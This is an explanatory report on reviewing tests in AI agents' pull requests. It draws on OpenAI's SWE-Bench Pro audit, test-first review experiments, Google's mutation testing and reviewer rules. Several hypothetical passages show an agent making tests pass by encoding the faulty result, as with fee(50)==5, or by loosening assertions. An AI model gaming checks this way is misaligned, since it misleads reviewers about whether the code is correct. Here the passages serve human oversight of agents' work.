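OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit that explicitly looked for weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly flawed. Five experienced engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own judgment from the request, the tests and a reference solution before consulting the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew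 its recommendation.

The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. There is no independent check on either figure, so the engineers may have found weaknesses that the agents missed, or they may have been too strict. Unlike the 2024 raters, the engineers had a category for weak tests and training in how to use it. They could also compare each test with a reference solution, which reviewers of an agent's new code usually lack.

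## Trials of ways to improve the review of tests

OpenAI had five or more engineers examine each suspect task, but few teams could spare that many for ordinary pull requests. Measures that take less work change the order in which reviewers see files, show them faults that the tests would miss, or set rules about who must read the tests. Two experiments have studied file order, and Google has shown reviewers artificial faults for years.

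### Reading the tests first

In test-first review, the reviewer reads the changed tests before the changed production code. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) compared this order with the reverse in an online experiment with 92 participants. Most were professional developers, and 62% reviewed code at least weekly.

The participants reviewed changes to JPacman, an open-source version of the game Pac-Man. The researchers chose it because they wanted code that no participant knew but whose requirements everyone would understand. One change added a feature and its tests, and the other reorganized production code and added a test. The two changes contained nine bugs, most of them planted, such as copying mistakes and wrong boundary checks. They also contained five maintainability problems, such as misleading names, which make code harder to work with but don't cause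 it to malfunction.

The software assigned each review at random to one of three conditions. Test-first reviewers saw the tests when the page opened and could switch to the production code with a button. Production-first reviewers had the same button but started with the production code. Reviewers in the third condition saw only production code. Participants could stop after one review or do a second.

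| Average result | Tests first | Production first | Production only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Test-first reviewers found more than twice the share of test bugs that production-first reviewers did. In a model that controlled for time spent, the participant's experience and which change they reviewed, the odds of finding a test bug were about 3.25 times as high in test-first review (e^1.18, from a log-odds coefficient of 1.18). The paper's text gives 3.49, which doesn't match that coefficient. With a standard error of 0.46, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 8, so test-first review probably helps,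 but the benefit could be small or very large.

However, the odds of finding a maintainability problem in production code were 71% lower than when reviewers saw only that code. The difference in production bugs found (28% versus 33%) was not significant, but the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect modest effects. A team that reviews agents' work might accept this trade-off, since automatic code checkers can find some maintainability problems but can't find a wrong expected value in a test.

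Other details also make the size of the benefit uncertain. The paper reports 154 reviews, but its breakdown by condition adds up to 183. Which code change was reviewed mattered more than the order, and the odds of finding a test bug were almost seven times as high in one change as in the other. Because the study used only two changes, its results can't show how much the order would matter for other changes.

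Some production-first reviewers may never have pressed the button to see the tests. The researchers couldn't confirm that everyone did, though they report very similar results from a reanalysis meant to address this problem. If many reviewers skipped the tests, the experiment partly measured the benefit of making tests hard to miss. That would still be useful to a team, but a tool that required reviewers to open every test file might then work as well as showing the tests first.

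The results don't separate wrong expected values from other bugs in tests, so 40% is not a detection rate for fault-encoding tests. The participants also had some idea of how Pac-Man should behave, whereas someone reviewing the shop's pull request would have to read the request first.

### Why few developers start with the tests

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers, all of whom said they review test files. Of these, 5% always start with the tests, 13% almost always, 42% sometimes, 27% almost never and 13% never.

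The most common reason developers gave for not starting with the tests was that production code matters more. Others said that they follow the order in which the tool lists the files, or that tests make sense only to someone who already understands the production code. One developer reads the production code first to "form my own opinion of what should be tested". This helps a reviewer notice missing tests when the code is right, but with an agent's code, the reviewer can adopt the agent's mistake. For example, someone who reads `total > 50` before considering what to test may well conclude that delivery should be charged on an order of 50.

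Six developers start their review with the production code when they know it well and with the tests when they don't, because the tests help them understand the code. For an agent's pull request, this habit leads the reviewers who know least about the intended behavior to learn it from the agent's tests.

### Moving a file up the list

Test-first review may help mainly because reviewers find more bugs in the files they see first, whether or not those files are tests. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, moving the boundary error in the discount rule from the last file to the first raised its detection rate by 25 percentage points, and both files contained production code. In the test-first experiment, the difference for test bugs was 23 points. Bacchelli (2022), who worked on both experiments, suggested in a talk that showing tests first may simply counteract reviewers' prejudice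 against test files.

Later accounts have misstated the size of the position effect. The odds of finding the boundary error were 64% lower when its file came last, but Rahman and colleagues reported that a bug in the first file was "64% more likely" to be found. The slides for Bacchelli's talk, *Code review effectiveness*, give 175%, which is the increase in the odds. The probability of finding the error was about 69% higher when its file came first.

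The effect also depends on the bug. Participants found the missing `break` statement 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. Tired readers may overlook a wrong boundary more easily because they have to compare the code with its documentation, while a missing `break` is visible in the code itself. If so, reviewers would probably also miss more wrong expected values in later files, but this is a guess from two bugs.

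After the review, the researchers showed participants both bugs and asked whether the file's position had influenced them. About three quarters said no for each bug, so many reviewers probably wouldn't think to compensate for the order. A tool could compensate by listing tests first, but this would move production code toward the end, where reviewers might miss its boundary errors more easily.

Data from real projects give reordering less support. In the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position had a hidden bug by their broad definition. The correlation between position and hidden bugs was only 0.02. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so even this small difference may reflect the size of the change more than the order of reading.

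### How Google shows mutants to reviewers

Reordering brings tests to a reviewer's attention but doesn't help the reviewer judge them. Google's review tool gives more specific help by displaying mutants that the tests failed to detect. Petrović and Ivanković (2018), in *State of Mutation Testing at Google*, described a system then used by 6,000 engineers. By the time of *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), more than 24,000 developers were using it. The system works in four steps:

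1. When a developer sends a change for review, the system finds the changed lines that tests run. It ignores the others, because a mutant in a line that no test runs would always survive.
2. It skips lines where a new test would be of little use, such as those that only write to a log. Google's engineers wrote the rules for this step, using developers' feedback.
3. It creates at most one mutant for each remaining line. It may replace an arithmetic operator, a comparison, or a connector such as "and", insert an operator such as "not", or delete a statement. It favors kinds of mutant that survived the tests and that developers found useful in similar code.
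4. It runs the tests on each mutant. The tests kill about 87% of them, and the tool displays some of the survivors as comments on the lines concerned, up to an average of seven per changed file.

In a sample of 5,000 changes, conventional mutation testing would have created a median of 820 mutants per change, while Google's method, with its filters, created seven. Without the filters, developers would have considered most mutants a waste of time. For example, changing the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16 creates a mutant that a test could detect, but that test would fail whenever somebody adjusted the capacity.

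A reviewer who thinks a mutant reveals a real gap can click "Please fix", and the author has to respond before merging. Authors and reviewers can also click "Not useful". Petrović and colleagues report that the share of useful mutants rose from 15% early on to 89%. These figures cover only the mutants that developers chose to give feedback on, which were 66,798 of the 2.1 million displayed, or about 3%. The rest may have been less useful or ignored.

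### A mutant at the shop's boundary

A surviving mutant can show a reviewer the exact case to consider. Suppose the agent had submitted only the tests for orders of 20 and 80. If the system changed `total > 50` to `total >= 50`, both tests would still pass, and the reviewer would see a comment at that line. A reviewer who knew the shop's rule might then realize that the mutant is correct and the original code is wrong.

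But the reviewer might click "Please fix" without thinking about which version is right. The agent could then run the function, see that it returns 5 for an order of 50, and add `assert fee(50) == 5`. This kills the mutant and removes the comment. The pull request, which lacked a test, now has one that encodes the fault, and it looks better tested than before.

The comment might also never appear. Google's system makes only one mutant per line and shows reviewers only mutants that survive the tests. Of the five replacements it has for a comparison, only `>=` would survive the tests for 20 and 80. If the agent had submitted all three of its original tests, the wrong test for 50 would have killed that mutant too.

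### What developers do about mutants

In *Please fix this mutant*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2023) tracked how developers responded to 2,806 displayed mutants across 1,538 changes. They counted a mutant as resolved if the tests killed it, or a similar one, by the time the change was merged. Developers resolved 38% of all mutants and 60% of those that a reviewer had marked "Please fix". Developers also resolved 12% to 30% of those marked "Not useful", depending on the size of the change, which suggests that some mutants are resolved by tests that developers would have written anyway.

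The researchers read the discussions in 51 changes whose "Please fix" mutants had all been resolved. In 33, the author added or modified a test, and in another 13 the author first had to reorganize the code to make it testable. In three, the mutant led to a discussion about whether the code was needed. Some authors explained assumptions the reviewer hadn't known about, and others removed code that turned out to be redundant. These discussions help most with the problem of intent because they bring out knowledge that isn't in the code, but they were rare.

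In 60 other changes, the "Please fix" mutants remained unresolved. In 27, the developers argued that the requested test wasn't worth adding, and in 16 they postponed the work. In another 14, they had tried to resolve the mutant, but the system failed to show them that it was still alive. An agent may be less inclined than a person to argue against a pointless test, so a team that lets agents respond to mutants could end up with more tests that nobody needs.

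### Whether mutants lead to better tests

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied the long-term effect of showing mutants to developers, using data on nearly 15 million mutants in about 447,000 files. For comparison, they used 8.8 million changes from projects where developers saw coverage but no mutants. They measured testing by counting "hunks", separate blocks of added or edited lines in test files. During review, the median change gained one hunk of test code if developers saw mutants and none if they saw only coverage.

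The difference grew with time. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it. The rank correlation was 0.9, compared with −0.24 in the coverage group. These correlations use the average number of hunks at each level of exposure, which smooths out most of the variation between files, so the 0.9 figure is little help in predicting how any one file will develop. Projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so those that did may already have cared more about tests. The researchers did rule out some other explanations, such as larger changes.

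The tests became more sensitive as well as more numerous. New mutants were less likely to survive in files where developers had already seen more mutants (a correlation of −0.50). To see whether this would help with real bugs, the researchers examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. For 70% of them, at least one mutant survived the tests of the faulty version but was caught by the tests that came with the fix. The researchers conclude that showing such a mutant during the original review could have prevented the bug.

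A mutant could have helped catch the bug, but only if the developer had then written a test with the right expected value. The people who wrote the tests for the fixes already knew what had gone wrong. A developer or an agent who wrote a test for the mutant before anyone had noticed the bug might have copied the faulty result into the test as the expected value. The researchers also examined 50 of the bugs with no matching mutant and found that some were errors in the specification itself. They write that mutation testing can help establish that an algorithm is correctly implemented "but not whether the correct algorithm is implemented".

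They also consider whether developers write poor tests just to get rid of mutants. They doubt it, partly because such tests "would not pass code review", which assumes that reviewers read tests carefully enough to notice.

### Coverage displays and comparisons with the old code

Teams can adopt several simpler measures without building a system like Google's. One is to display coverage for each test separately, which shows reviewers what code a test runs and therefore whether a mock has replaced the code it is meant to check. This also addresses the complaint that reviewers can't tell which test belongs to which function. In the shop example, a display that distinguished branches would show that the tests for 20 and 50 both take the branch that charges 5 euros, and a reviewer who knew the rule could spot the error from the display alone.

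The evidence on coverage displays mostly concerns total coverage. *Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) tracked the adoption of coverage for five years and surveyed 3,000 developers, of whom 512 replied. It measured use and opinion, not how many wrong tests reviewers catch. The coverage group in the mutant study gives a more direct indication. The median change in that group gained no test code during review, though many of those changes may already have had good coverage.

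Another check is to run new tests on the old code to see whether they fail when the behavior is wrong. Suppose `fee` is already in use, a customer complains about paying for delivery on an order of 50, and an agent rewrites the function without correcting the boundary. Its new test, `fee(50) == 5`, passes on both versions, so the test is no evidence that the agent fixed anything. But suppose the agent instead changes the threshold to 40 and adds `fee(45) == 0`. This test is wrong, since customers should still be charged for delivery on an order of 45, but the comparison would not catch it because it fails on the old code and passes on the new, as a good test of a fix should.

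Meta's just-in-time testing comes closest to a trial of this comparison. The benefit came from asking engineers about the change in behavior as well as from running the tests.

### Rules for reviewers

A team can require agents to submit changes to existing tests separately from production code. This makes a deleted or loosened assertion easier to see, because reviewers aren't reading production code at the same time. Review records show that test files drew comments more often when reviewed alone, but this was not tested in a trial, and separation may not be the reason. If the code goes first, customers may already be using it before the tests arrive. If the tests go first, they should fail until the code arrives, which at least shows that they can fail.

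A checklist could cover all seven checks that the shop's pull request needs, but its usefulness depends heavily on the wording. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which reviewers inspected requirements documents using either a general checklist or detailed instructions for finding particular kinds of defect. The first experiments favored the detailed instructions, but some later ones contradicted that result. A reviewer can easily tick "Are the tests correct?" without reading anything. If the checklist instead asks the reviewer to copy the sentence of the request that determines the fee for an order of 50, and then write down the fee, the review takes longer but leaves something that a colleague can check.

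Another option is to require approval from a particular person whenever a change touches test files. GitHub can do this with a file that assigns owners to parts of the repository. This ensures that someone approves the tests, but not that they read them. According to Rahman and colleagues, McIntosh and others found that projects' software quality was correlated with the share of changes that were reviewed. That gives some support for requiring review in general, but is little evidence about test files in particular. For the shop, the best person to approve `fee(50) == 5` might be whoever sets the prices, even if they have never written a test, because a testing expert could confirm that the test is sensitive and still not know the fee rule.

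A team could also check whether its required reviewers pay attention. *Towards better code reviews* describes a tool that lets authors plant mutations in a pull request and measure how many the reviewer notices. Its developers tried it with eight people and call the results promising. A team could plant wrong expected values in the same way to estimate how many its reviewers catch, but it would have to remove them all before merging.

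Finally, a team can ask for a counterexample before approval. The reviewer names an input that might prove the test or code wrong and works out the right result from the request. For the shop, an obvious choice is 50. This helps with the checks on boundaries and expected values. The developers who thought aloud for Kaufman and Murali mostly tried counterexamples only when they were already suspicious. A rule would make reviewers try one even on assertions that look fine. But those developers chose their own strategies, so the study doesn't show how well people do when a counterexample is required. Reviewers can also work out the wrong value, as some programmers did in the TiCoder trial, so anyone whose answer differs from the assertion should recheck the request before asking the agent to change anything.

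### AI reviewers and summaries

An AI reviewer can apply many of these measures automatically, such as listing requirements that have no test, suggesting inputs near a boundary, or flagging a loosened assertion. Goldman reports in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* that developers can act on a substantial proportion of comments written by language models. As with Google's mutants, however, a resolved comment is not necessarily correct. If an AI reviewer objected to `fee(50) == 0` because the code returns 5, the developer could resolve the comment by changing the expected value from 0 to 5, which would make the test wrong.

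Some evidence suggests that a comment on one problem doesn't make reviewers overlook others. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw a comment that pointed out a bug. The comment reminded them of a kind of bug that developers don't usually look for and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, didn't make them overlook other kinds. A comment such as "this test doesn't show where its expected value comes from" might work in the same way, although the experiment used a correct comment, and AI reviewers also make incorrect ones.

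OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives some idea of how accurately automation can direct people to faulty tests. Engineers confirmed 87% of the tasks that an automated filter had flagged. They didn't review the tasks it had passed, so the audit doesn't show how many broken ones the filter missed. The engineers formed their own opinions before reading an automated summary. Reviewers of an agent's pull request would do well to do the same, because a persuasive summary can repeat the misreading that produced the code.

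Without the benchmark's written requests and reference solutions, an AI reviewer would have to infer the intended behavior from the code, its documentation and the rest of the project. If the reviewer and the agent are the same model, they may misinterpret an ambiguous request the same way.

### Whether more reading helps without more knowledge

One objection is that nearly all these measures give reviewers more to read without telling them what the software should do. Even the small ones take time. Test-first reviews lasted an average of 44 seconds longer than production-first reviews, though the difference wasn't significant. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* says that evaluating and resolving a single mutant takes several minutes.

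The objection is largely right, and a simple model shows why. Let k be the chance that a reviewer knows the rule that a test should follow, r the chance that they read the assertion, and j the chance that they judge it correctly if they do both. If these chances are independent, and reviewers never catch a wrong expected value without knowing the rule, the chance of catching it is

k × r × j.

Suppose, using invented values, that k is 0.4, r is 0.5 and j is 0.8. Reviewers then catch 16% of wrong expected values. Making them read every assertion raises r to 1 and the catch rate to 32%, and no improvement in attention can raise it further. Writing the rule into every request instead raises k to 1 and the catch rate to 40%. Doing both raises the catch rate to 80%. Whatever the real values are, each measure helps more when the other is in place. A measure such as test-first review would therefore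 help most in a team that has clear requests but ignores its test files, and would help little in one that already reads every test but rarely writes down its rules.

Some aids can also increase knowledge by turning a line of code into a question for someone who knows the answer, as Meta's messages to engineers and TiCoder's questions to users did. For the shop, a tool could take the surviving mutant with `>=`, find an order total on which the two versions differ, and ask "Should an order of exactly 50 euros pay for delivery?" Whoever sets the prices could answer in seconds without reading any code, and the answer could go into the request and the test. If the agent were asked instead, it might answer from its original misreading.
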